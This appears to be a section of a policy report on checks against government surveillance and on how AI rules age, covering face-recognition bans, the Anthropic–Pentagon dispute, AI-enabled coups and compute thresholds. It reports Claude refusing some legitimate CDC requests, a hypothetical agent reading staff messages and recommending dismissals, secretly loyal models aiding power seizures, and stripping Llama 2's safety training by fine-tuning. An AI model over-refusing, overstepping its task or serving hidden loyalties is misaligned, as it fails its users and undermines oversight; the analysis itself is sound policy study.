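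Even when a warrant application is honest, the judge sees only one case. Suppose software could detect every minor offence in a city, and the police sought warrants only against people who had criticised the mayor. Each application might show probable cause. Bambauer wants courts to ask whether the police use such searches even-handedly, and to allow arrest and imprisonment only for conduct bad enough to justify them. She admits this would take a drastic change in constitutional law.

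Legislative approval comes before the police acquire a tool. Since 2016, more than twenty American cities and counties have passed surveillance ordinances, most based on a model from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Under these ordinances, a police department must publish a policy that explains what the technology collects, who may see the data and how long the department keeps them. The council then holds a public hearing and votes, and the department reports every year on how it used the technology. This process gives the public the debate that Ohm wanted whenever the police adopt a new tool.

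San Diego's streetlights show why a council should vote on surveillance technology before the police use it. In 2016 the council approved a $30 million programme of energy-saving streetlights, some of which had cameras for counting traffic. In 2018 the police began using the footage in investigations, and several council members said they had not known what they were buying. The city did not pass a surveillance ordinance until 2022, and by then detectives relied on the cameras.

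Independent audits of past conduct can change how officials behave. Section 702, an American law, allows intelligence agencies to collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants, and the database of these messages includes many to and from Americans. Justice Department reviewers checked the FBI's searches of it, and according to a court opinion published in 2023, more than 278,000 were improper. Some of these searches were for people arrested at the racial-justice protests of 2020. The FBI changed its software so that agents had to deliberately choose to search this database and give a written reason, and searches about Americans fell sharply. But audits depend on complete logs and on auditors who keep their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who audit federal agencies, in one night.

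Courts can also exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, which removes one reason for obtaining it. This works only if prosecutors bring charges and the defendant learns how the police found the evidence. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, so often no judge examines the search. Exclusion also doesn't help protesters whose names the police put on a list without charging them.

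Finally, a supplier can require the government to agree to limits on how it uses a product, and can sue or stop supplying the product if the government breaks the agreement. Unlike the other four checks, this one comes from a private company, which is why it caused a bitter dispute in 2026.

### How police got round the face-recognition bans

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its departments from using face recognition, and more than a dozen others followed. The city's supervisors soon had to amend the ordinance because it accidentally covered iPhones that city employees could unlock with their faces, but evasion by police was a more serious problem.

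The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in Austin, Texas, had received results of at least 13 face searches from a neighbouring town's police since the city's 2020 ban on face recognition. San Francisco officers had asked other agencies for at least five searches, none of which produced a match. San Francisco's ordinance already forbade departments to use information from someone else's face-recognition software, so a broader definition would not have prevented these requests. The police department acknowledged that the requests broke the rule, but the city imposed no penalty.

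During the protests after George Floyd's murder in 2020, San Francisco police also watched live video from a business association's network of more than 300 cameras for about a week, without the Board of Supervisors' approval. Three activists sued, but in 2022 a judge ruled for the city, largely because the police had used the network once, before the ordinance took effect.

New Orleans had the most elaborate safeguards of the three cities. Its council banned face recognition in December 2020 and relaxed the ban in 2022, after murders rose. Police could then request searches for suspects in violent crimes, trained examiners at a state centre had to check any match, and the department had to report to the council. But the Post found in 2025 that officers had been receiving automatic alerts on their phones for two years from Project NOLA, a private non-profit whose cameras compared the faces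 of passers-by with a watch list. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests, and the department left them out of its reports to the council. The police chief suspended the alerts shortly before the story appeared.

In all three cities, the rule relied on the police to report their own violations, and journalists had to uncover them from emails, police records and interviews. This is a good reason to give an outside auditor direct access to officers' messages and to the logs of agencies and companies that help the police.

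The bans still seem to have greatly reduced the use of face recognition. New York, which has no ban, used it in at least 22,000 cases between 2016 and 2019. New York has about ten times as many people as San Francisco, so at a similar rate San Francisco would have had about 2,200 cases in three years. Reporters found five requests in about four years. They may have missed many requests, but probably not thousands.

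Political support for the rules was less durable. In March 2024 San Francisco's voters let the police try out a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy for it to the Board of Supervisors. By then officers may well depend on it, as Collingridge would have predicted.

### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

A city's voters can weaken a check, and a national government with a large enough majority can rewrite the constitution. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned assemblies that violate a 2021 law against showing homosexuality to children. The main target was Budapest Pride. The new law let the police use face recognition to identify people who attended banned assemblies and fine them up to 200,000 forints, about €500. A month later, parliament amended the constitution to put children's protection above the right to assemble.

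The EU AI Act's ban on live face recognition by police had applied since February, and its exceptions could hardly justify searching for people because they had joined a march. Civil-liberties groups argued that the Hungarian system broke the ban. But Hungary could argue that the identification was not live, because its police sent pictures to a forensic institute for comparison afterwards. Member states also had until August to appoint the authorities that would enforce the ban.

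The European Commission said it was examining the law, and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, publicly asked Hungary to let the march go ahead. The Commission had opened no case over the face recognition by 28 June, when more than 100,000 people marched despite the ban. In July the police announced that they would not fine the participants, although prosecutors later charged Budapest's mayor with organising a banned event. The size of the crowd probably protected people better than the AI Act did, because fining so many would have been politically and practically difficult, whereas a march of 300 people in a small town would not have had that protection.

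### The national-security exemption

A government can avoid the AI Act if it uses a system exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, notes that the Act excludes defence entirely. The exemption applies whoever runs the system, so a private contractor can benefit too. The Act does not apply when an intelligence service uses face recognition to look for foreign spies, but it does apply if the service lends the same system to police who are looking for shoplifters.

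The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so EU legislators could not simply have decided to regulate it. The word "exclusively" in the AI Act's national security exemption gives courts some room to stop abuse. In 2020, in cases about telephone and internet records, the Court of Justice held that governments that made companies hand over data could not escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The court has not yet settled how far that reasoning applies to an AI system that a security service runs itself.

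The European Convention on Human Rights, which is separate from EU law, has no such exemption. The European Court of Human Rights relies on institutional checks in this area. In 2016 it ruled that Hungary's secret anti-terrorism surveillance violated the right to privacy, partly because a government minister could authorise it without a judge. In 2022 it found the same violation, since Hungary had not changed the arrangement and the court could not force it to.

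### Buying data instead of getting a warrant

American agencies can often get information without a judge's approval by buying it. Phone apps collect location data from their users, and brokers resell it. Since *Carpenter*, police have needed a warrant to demand a week of someone's location records from a phone company, but several federal agencies have bought similar records without one. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought. The NSA confirmed in 2024 that it was buying records of Americans' internet use.

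Kerr would leave agencies' purchases of data from brokers outside the Fourth Amendment for now, partly because few court cases involve them. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* answers that the cases are rare because agencies work hard to keep the purchases out of court documents, and some brokers' contracts forbid customers to mention them in legal proceedings. When nobody discloses a purchase, judges cannot exclude the evidence that came from it.

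In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 to require a warrant or court order for many government purchases of personal data, but the Senate did not take up the bill. Montana passed its own restriction in 2025. Agencies argue that it would be odd to bar only American investigators from buying data that anyone else can buy, including foreign governments. But American investigators, unlike foreign governments, can use the data to arrest people in the United States.

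AI makes this gap more serious. An analyst with a billion location records can follow up only a few people, but software can work out where everyone in the records sleeps, worships and sees a doctor, and whom they meet. An agency may be able to buy all the records lawfully, but Congress has never voted on whether agencies may combine them into a profile of every adult in the country.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

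Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for refusing a request from the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. This account relies mainly on Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

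The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model. Its chief executive, Amodei, wrote that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept, threatening otherwise to designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for some, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do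 business with the company. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the second ruling in detail.

| | Trial court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
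|---|---|---|
| Statute | Covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | A 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product |
| Result | Anthropic won on nearly all its claims | Anthropic lost, two to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one before the designation | One afterwards was enough |
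| Anthropic's control over Claude | None once the department has installed a model | Anthropic shapes each new version through training |

The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so the two rulings are compatible. But the judges disagree about the government's motive. The majority's main evidence, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), was that Anthropic had argued publicly for limits throughout 2024 and 2025 while the department kept giving it work. Judge Lin gave more weight to what officials said when they punished the company, including Hegseth's complaint about its "arrogance".

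On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. About 90% of the department's classified AI work had left Anthropic by early September, Constantin reports. In October, the chief technology officer of Palantir, a major defence contractor, said that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's AI with no effect on operations, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*.

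### Should a supplier set limits?

The government's main argument is that voters elect a president and a Congress to decide how the country fights, and nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Michael said the company had offered exceptions to its restrictions only if officials called to request them, which would be impractical during an attack. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but officials said they could no longer be sure the software would keep working.

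People can support the department without thinking it should have punished Anthropic for its speech. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a product on which missions depend. The objection would apply equally to a company with worse values than Anthropic's, such as one that forbade the army to use its model to defend an ally its owner had a grudge against.

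The argument for Anthropic's position begins with what a supplier knows about its product. A company that has tested a model for months may know that it confuses civilians with soldiers, and would be expected to warn the government, just as a helicopter maker would be expected to warn a customer who planned to overload a helicopter. This is a good reason to limit autonomous weapons until the models improve. It is a much weaker reason to limit surveillance, because the fear there is mainly that the model would be effective.

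The better argument on surveillance is that "lawful" is a weak limit while the law lags behind. Analysing purchased location data about millions of Americans may well be lawful, so a promise to obey the law would permit it. Anthropic's term would have covered that gap until Congress did. According to Clearinghouse, employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers and 149 former judges were among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta joined calls for a rehearing in the autumn.

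Both sides agree that the department could have bought its AI elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. They disagree about whether it could also label the company a security risk. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that Anthropic's replacement would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. That is a serious problem even for people who think Anthropic's terms were wrong, because a company can act as a check on the government only if it is free to refuse.

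Even without that threat, a supplier's refusal does not restrain a government for long if it has other suppliers. If four companies make suitable models and each independently has an even chance of refusing a particular use, all four will refuse only one time in sixteen. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns. Congress is a better source of such limits because a statute would bind the government whichever company it chose, but Congress had not set any in this case.

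### When the people who might refuse are gone

All these checks depend on the state needing many people to carry out its orders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, argues that AI could end that need. Rulers have always needed soldiers, police officers, clerks and technicians, who can refuse, delay, leak or resign. If AI systems can do the same jobs, a leader needs far fewer willing people.

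In March 2004, James Comey, then acting attorney general, refused to certify that the NSA's bulk collection of internet records was legal. He and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign, and President Bush stopped the collection. It resumed four months later, after the officials had forced the government to seek approval from the secret surveillance court, which granted it under the pen-register law.

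A rough calculation shows how much surveillance labour AI could replace. If reading one person's messages takes an hour a day, an employee who works eight hours can watch eight people, so watching a million would take 125,000 employees, any of whom might talk to a journalist. If each person writes and receives 7,000 tokens of text a day, an AI system run by a few technicians could read all 7 billion tokens for $3,500 a day, at $0.50 per million tokens.

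Davidson and his co-authors identify three dangers. Leaders could build AI workforces loyal to them personally instead of to the law. Someone could secretly train a model to serve a particular person, and the model might pass that loyalty on to its successors. And a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan and carry out a seizure of power before anyone else could respond.

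Human refusal to carry out orders may never have been a dependable check on governments. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees in 1989, and very few of them rebelled. Officials can also refuse for bad reasons, as when American sheriffs declined to protect civil-rights marchers. But a ruler can't know in advance how many people will refuse, and that uncertainty is a restraint. A ruler who can privately test an AI workforce and retrain it until it obeys has much less reason to fear refusal.

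### Proposed remedies

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and governments to require that AI in official roles follow the law. They also want outside experts to check models for secret loyalties before the government uses them. Several institutions would share access to the most capable systems, so that neither a president nor a company's chief executive could control those systems alone.

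A model that refuses illegal orders could be a better check than a clerk who might obey out of fear, since every copy would refuse. However, the copies would also share the same mistakes. According to Judge Lin's order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude in 2025 and found that it refused some of the agency's legitimate requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, but in a war or an epidemic, even a short delay could lead to deaths.

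The appeals court majority held that a company's good intentions don't matter if it manipulates a product to deny some of its functions, and it counted training as a form of manipulation. Under that ruling, a developer that adopted the remedy of training its model to refuse certain orders might be treated as a supply-chain risk. Congress could prevent this by requiring such refusals, or by stating that openly disclosed limits are not sabotage, which was roughly Henderson's view of the existing law.

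Some proposals would keep people in the chain of command. A statute could require a named official to approve every arrest or use of force that an AI system recommends. But the official would need enough time to consider each recommendation. Someone who has to review 1,000 of them in an eight-hour day can spend about 29 seconds on each, and will probably approve nearly all of them.

AI can also help the people who check governments. Suppose a police department makes 50,000 searches a year, 20 of which are improper, and an auditor reads a random 1% of the log. The auditor has about an 18% chance of finding even one improper search. An AI system could read the whole log and pass the suspicious entries to the auditor. It would still miss searches that officers had left out or justified with a convincing lie, so the auditor would also need to compare the log with records from other agencies and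 suppliers. Because AI can help with oversight, Davidson and his co-authors want legislatures and courts to have AI as capable as the executive's. A council that gives its police a powerful system could start by giving one to its own auditor.

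## Which rules survive a change in what AI can do

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, and legislators did not agree on the Act's main terms until December 2023. Because the technology changed during the drafting, successive versions of the text show which kinds of rule survived the change.

### From a list of techniques to a definition

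The 2021 draft defined AI as software that generates outputs such as predictions or decisions and is built with a technique on an attached list. The list covered machine learning, methods based on logic and stored knowledge (such as expert systems), and statistical methods (including search and optimisation). The Commission could update the list without a new statute, and said its definition was as technology-neutral and future-proof as possible.

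Some critics found the definition too broad, and others found it too narrow. It covered statistical methods, which include simple regression, so a bank that scored loan applicants with a formula from the 1980s would have counted as using AI. Much of the industry wanted a narrow definition based on machine learning, so that companies would know whether the rules applied to them. Supporters of a broad definition replied that a narrow one would leave out many systems that threaten people's rights. A list of techniques also lets a developer argue that a new method isn't on it.

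The final Act replaces the list with a definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence its surroundings. The word "infers" is meant to exclude ordinary software. The Act's introductory recitals explain the word partly by referring to machine learning and logic-based methods, so some of the old list remains as guidance.

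The new definition is better, but ChatGPT did not make it necessary, because the 2021 list already included deep learning, the method behind ChatGPT. The problem was instead in the draft's rules about a system's purpose.

### A model without an intended purpose

Under the 2021 draft, a company's duties depended mainly on what it intended its system to do. This suits a program that ranks job applicants. But a general-purpose model can rank applicants, write cover letters and explain chemistry, and its developer need not intend any of these uses. The developer might therefore have had almost no duties, while a small recruitment firm that built a product on the model would have had to document training data it had never seen.

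In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and preferred codes of conduct. They argued that a separate tier of duties for the largest models would violate technology neutrality, because the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". France and Germany also had commercial reasons, since Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, two of Europe's most prominent developers, were based there. The three governments described the Act's original design accurately, but keeping to it would have left the recruitment firm responsible for problems that only the model's developer could fix.

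The compromise added a chapter on general-purpose models. All developers of these models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce this chapter. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

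The chapter that departed from neutrality took effect before most of the neutral rules it was added to. The last rules on high-risk uses will not apply until August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026. One reason is that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. They had published only one by October 2026. The neutral wording had postponed technical choices that still had to be made.

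### Did the extra chapter make the Act last?

Atte Ojanen studied nine policy documents from the Act's drafting and early implementation and concludes that the chapter made the Act more future-proof. Without it, the Act would not have covered the most important AI products of the following years. Ojanen thinks a provision should be judged by whether it widens or narrows what a law can cover as technology changes. By that test, a technology-specific clause can help a law last, and a technology-neutral one can make it outdated sooner.

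Schrepel (2025), in *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation*, draws nearly the opposite lesson, seeing the rush to add a chapter in the middle of drafting as proof that legislators cannot predict AI. He checked eight recent EU digital laws against fourteen criteria for adaptability. About three-quarters required collecting some data on the law's effects, but six made reviews or revisions conditional, using phrases such as "where appropriate". In all eight, only the Commission could start a revision.

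They agree on most of the facts but disagree about how much credit the Act deserves for a fix made before it became law. ChatGPT arrived while legislators could still rewrite the text. If they had finished in the summer of 2022, they would have needed an amending law to add the chapter. The episode is good evidence for Ojanen's view that specific rules can extend a law's reach, but it doesn't show that the finished Act can adapt by itself.

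Schrepel overstates his case in places. He writes that the Commission can add high-risk uses but not remove them, although Article 7 allows both. He also cites AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, as something no definition could have anticipated. The Act's definition of an AI system easily covers agents, but it is hard to decide which duties apply to them.

### SB 1047 and o1

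A similar surprise came while California was considering SB 1047. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released preview versions of o1, which improves with more inference compute, and a smaller model, o1-mini. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill seventeen days later, objecting that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

Ball and Ramakrishnan say observers disagree about whether SB 1047 would have covered o1. They say it almost certainly would not have covered o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full o1 in both subjects. The research group Epoch AI thinks these small models probably took fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, which would put them below the European threshold too.

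Inference compute can replace training. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a working solution to a programming problem, and software can check each attempt. After 60 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%, with no increase in training compute. Repeated attempts work best where checking is easy, as it often is in coding, and much less well for a business plan.

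Regulators could also set a threshold for inference, but it too would go out of date. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone make running a model of a given ability about three times as efficient each year. Regulators would also have to watch how people use models, which intrudes on privacy far more than inspecting a few training runs. *Beyond Training* examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use and found that companies already have commercial technology for fifteen. However, these tools work only if the company running the model cooperates, and they are much less effective when people run models on their own computers.

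### Reinforcement learning, distillation and teams of agents

Reinforcement learning makes training compute both harder to count and less informative. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that training after the initial stage once took about 1% of a model's compute, and by 2025 took perhaps 10 to 20%. If a developer uses 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in pretraining and later training makes up 20% of the total, the total is about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The model then exceeds the American threshold only if the law counts both stages. California's SB 53 counts both, but legislators still have to decide whether to count failed runs and the compute another model used to write practice material.

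Even within one company, the model trained with more compute is no longer reliably the better one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of the training compute. If the same ratio held for a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the copy would need only 3 × 10<sup>22</sup>, which is below the 10<sup>23</sup> that the European Commission's guidelines use to help identify a general-purpose model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that developers must also count the compute used for the original. This is sensible when one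 company makes both models, but a company that secretly copies a competitor's model may not know how much compute the competitor used, and has no reason to disclose the copying.

The guidelines work less well for small modifications. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, anyone who modifies a systemic-risk model takes on a developer's responsibilities for it if the modification uses more than a third of the threshold, about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which is less than 10<sup>23</sup> operations for a model just above the threshold. Someone could therefore remove a model's safety training, as Lermen and his colleagues did with Llama 2, and remain far below the limit.

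Teams of agents raise a different problem, because thresholds apply to one model at a time. A company could train ten specialists with 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations each and have them divide up a cyberattack. None would reach a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, although training all ten would take twice that many operations. Counting the whole team's training would catch this case, but might also cover a hospital that connected ten harmless programs. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned in January 2025 that the Act's focus on "models" could become a liability as systems and agents became important sources of risk.

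### How fast a threshold decays

Even without these changes, better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of *F* is

*t* = log *F* / log *r*

An ability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today will need only 10<sup>25</sup> in about 2.1 years if the requirement falls threefold each year (*F* = 10, so *t* = 1 / 0.477).

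The threefold rate is close to the 2.83-fold rate that Ho and colleagues found in 2024 for language models from 2012 to 2023, a result that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) re-examines. Newer estimates are mostly higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reached a median of about tenfold by one method, but called that method quite unreliable. The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by MIRI, which campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development. That estimate measures how little compute later developers need to reach an ability that someone has already demonstrated.

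| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for the requirement to fall from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.83-fold | 2.2 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 3.3 to 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 1 year |
| Epoch AI, 80% range | 2- to 50-fold | 3.3 years to 7 months |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60-fold | 7 months |

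If an ability needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, then by December 2026, a little over two years later, it would need about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> at the threefold rate and 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> at the tenfold rate. Both figures are below the European and American thresholds.

Decay may be slower for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of its estimated gains to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind most language models. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A developer with little compute would then benefit less. But those experiments were tiny compared with commercial training runs, and they leave out improvements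 in data, which Ho thinks matter a great deal.

### Which models are above the thresholds?

Outsiders have to estimate most developers' compute, so nobody has published a complete count for late 2026. Epoch AI's list, whose newest entries date from mid-2025, is the most detailed.

| Threshold | Models estimated to exceed it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 33, with another 22 uncertain | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
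| 10<sup>26</sup> | Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4 | About 30 by the start of 2027 |

The first forecast is from GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* and the second is from Epoch AI. The second may be too high, since Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train.

The list of 33 shows how poorly the threshold now sorts models. It includes Inflection-2, from 2023, and a model built by the oil company Aramco, but not o3-mini. The Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold, and its Joint Research Centre has published ideas for better criteria. One is a model's "reach", roughly how widely people use it, and the Centre's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* expected compute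 to be the main criterion anyway, because it gives a small office a clear place to start.

Critics disagree about whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher European threshold to spare local companies. Anthropic wants American legislators to lower theirs to 10<sup>25</sup>. The compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a threshold meant to cover only the frontier has to rise. One meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous ability has to fall, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

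### Purpose rules and agents

Purpose rules do not become outdated in this way. A ban on rejecting tenants because of their race applies whether the landlord's software took 10<sup>20</sup> operations to train or 10<sup>27</sup>. Open-ended agents are harder for these rules to cover, because they may choose uses that nobody had in mind.

Suppose a shop owner tells an AI agent to cut the company's costs by 10%. The agent compares suppliers, then reads the staff's messages, ranks employees by productivity and recommends dismissing three. The AI Act classifies evaluating employees as a high-risk use, which requires testing the software and informing the staff beforehand. But the developer sold a general assistant and the owner asked only for savings, so no one could have classified the use as high-risk before the agent ranked the staff.

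*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) argues that AI agents don't fit neatly into either of the Act's main categories, high-risk systems and general-purpose models. It recommends relying less on fixed roles once a product is on the market and requiring everyone involved, including the platforms that host models, to share the information others need to deal with an incident. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, and shared responsibility could suit large suppliers. Still, the proposal addresses a real gap, because developers of models without systemic risk have no duty to monitor them after release or report serious incidents.

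A test based on effects, like the one in Colorado's 2026 law, works better here because the agent influenced a decision about someone's job. The dismissed employees could use their rights under that law even though no one had planned to use AI to assess them. But the law cannot easily require advance testing for a use the agent has not yet come up with. Legislators could instead require agents to stop and ask their owner before making certain kinds of decision, so that the owner would have to choose the high-risk use openly.

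### Company triggers and cheap copies

A trigger based on a company's spending would have handled o1 well, because it would have covered OpenAI whatever method the company used. On the evidence since 2024, the $1 billion trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest holds up better than any compute threshold when methods change.

It holds up less well as costs fall. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. Suppose giving a model some dangerous ability costs $1 billion in compute today. If the compute needed also falls threefold a year, the cost is about $224 million after one year and $50 million after two. If it falls tenfold a year, the cost is about $67 million and then $4.5 million. The original developer would still be covered, but a company that caught up two years later might not be.

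Legislators could lower the trigger to $50 million, but regulators would then have to supervise many more companies, most of them harmless. At best, a company trigger gives hospitals, banks and software makers perhaps a year or two to prepare before developers that spend less catch up.

Open-weight models, whose weights are published, can remove even that delay. A rule on large developers can require tests before release, but it cannot cover the thousands of people who download the model afterwards. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controls on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A rule that applies only to companies would fail at about the same point, because the developer of such a model would no longer need to be a company.

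An institutional check such as a warrant requirement needs no new wording when software improves, but the number of searches it must control may grow. In the earlier example, reading the messages of a million people would cost about $3,500 a day. If the efficiency of running models keeps tripling each year, that falls to about $130 after three years. A city that once had to choose whom to watch could then afford to watch everyone, and judges would face far more applications unless the law also limited how many people one warrant could cover.

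### Ways to repair a rule

Every approach except the most general laws will need revision, so it matters a lot who can revise the rules and how quickly. The EU has tried several ways of revising them.

| Method | Example | Speed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Figure for identifying a general-purpose model | Rose tenfold, to 10<sup>23</sup>, about three months after the draft | Commission officials, though courts may disagree |
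| Delegated act | The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold | Planned by July 2025, but the figure was unchanged in September 2026 | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| Review date | Yearly review of the Act's prohibitions | Regular, but a review need not change anything | The Commission proposes, and legislators vote |
| Ordinary amendment | The 2026 changes to the Act | About six months from proposal to agreement | Parliament and the Council |

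Delegated acts let the Commission change details of a law without a new statute, so they should be much faster than an amendment. Article 51, in the text at ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". Yet the full legislature changed the Act's deadlines while the Commission was still considering the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the wider criteria for systemic risk. The delay is understandable, given that governments disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. It suggests that speed depends more on political agreement than on the formal procedure.

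The quick amendment was also easy in some respects, because it mostly gave companies more time. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. That is too dismissive of the new ban on sexual images, which legislators agreed to about four months after the Grok scandal. The Commission could not have added this ban by itself, because its delegated powers do not cover the list of prohibitions.

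That limit has a democratic purpose. Ojanen worries that delegated changes and industry-written standards move political choices away from elected representatives. The concern is weaker when a compute threshold is updated to keep covering the same ability, since that is mostly a technical correction and Parliament can still object. It is stronger when the decision is whether police may use a new form of surveillance, because that is a choice about people's freedom, and voters should be able to see who made it.

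Review dates preserve that control but often lead to little change. California's SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions, but leaves the decision to the legislature. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, also propose regular reviews of the European threshold, with continuing expert advice. In The Regulatory Review's *Pauses Will Not Fix the European Union's AI Act*, Schrepel suggests that a set number of incidents, or a set compliance cost for small companies, should trigger a revision, which would make some reviews harder to ignore.

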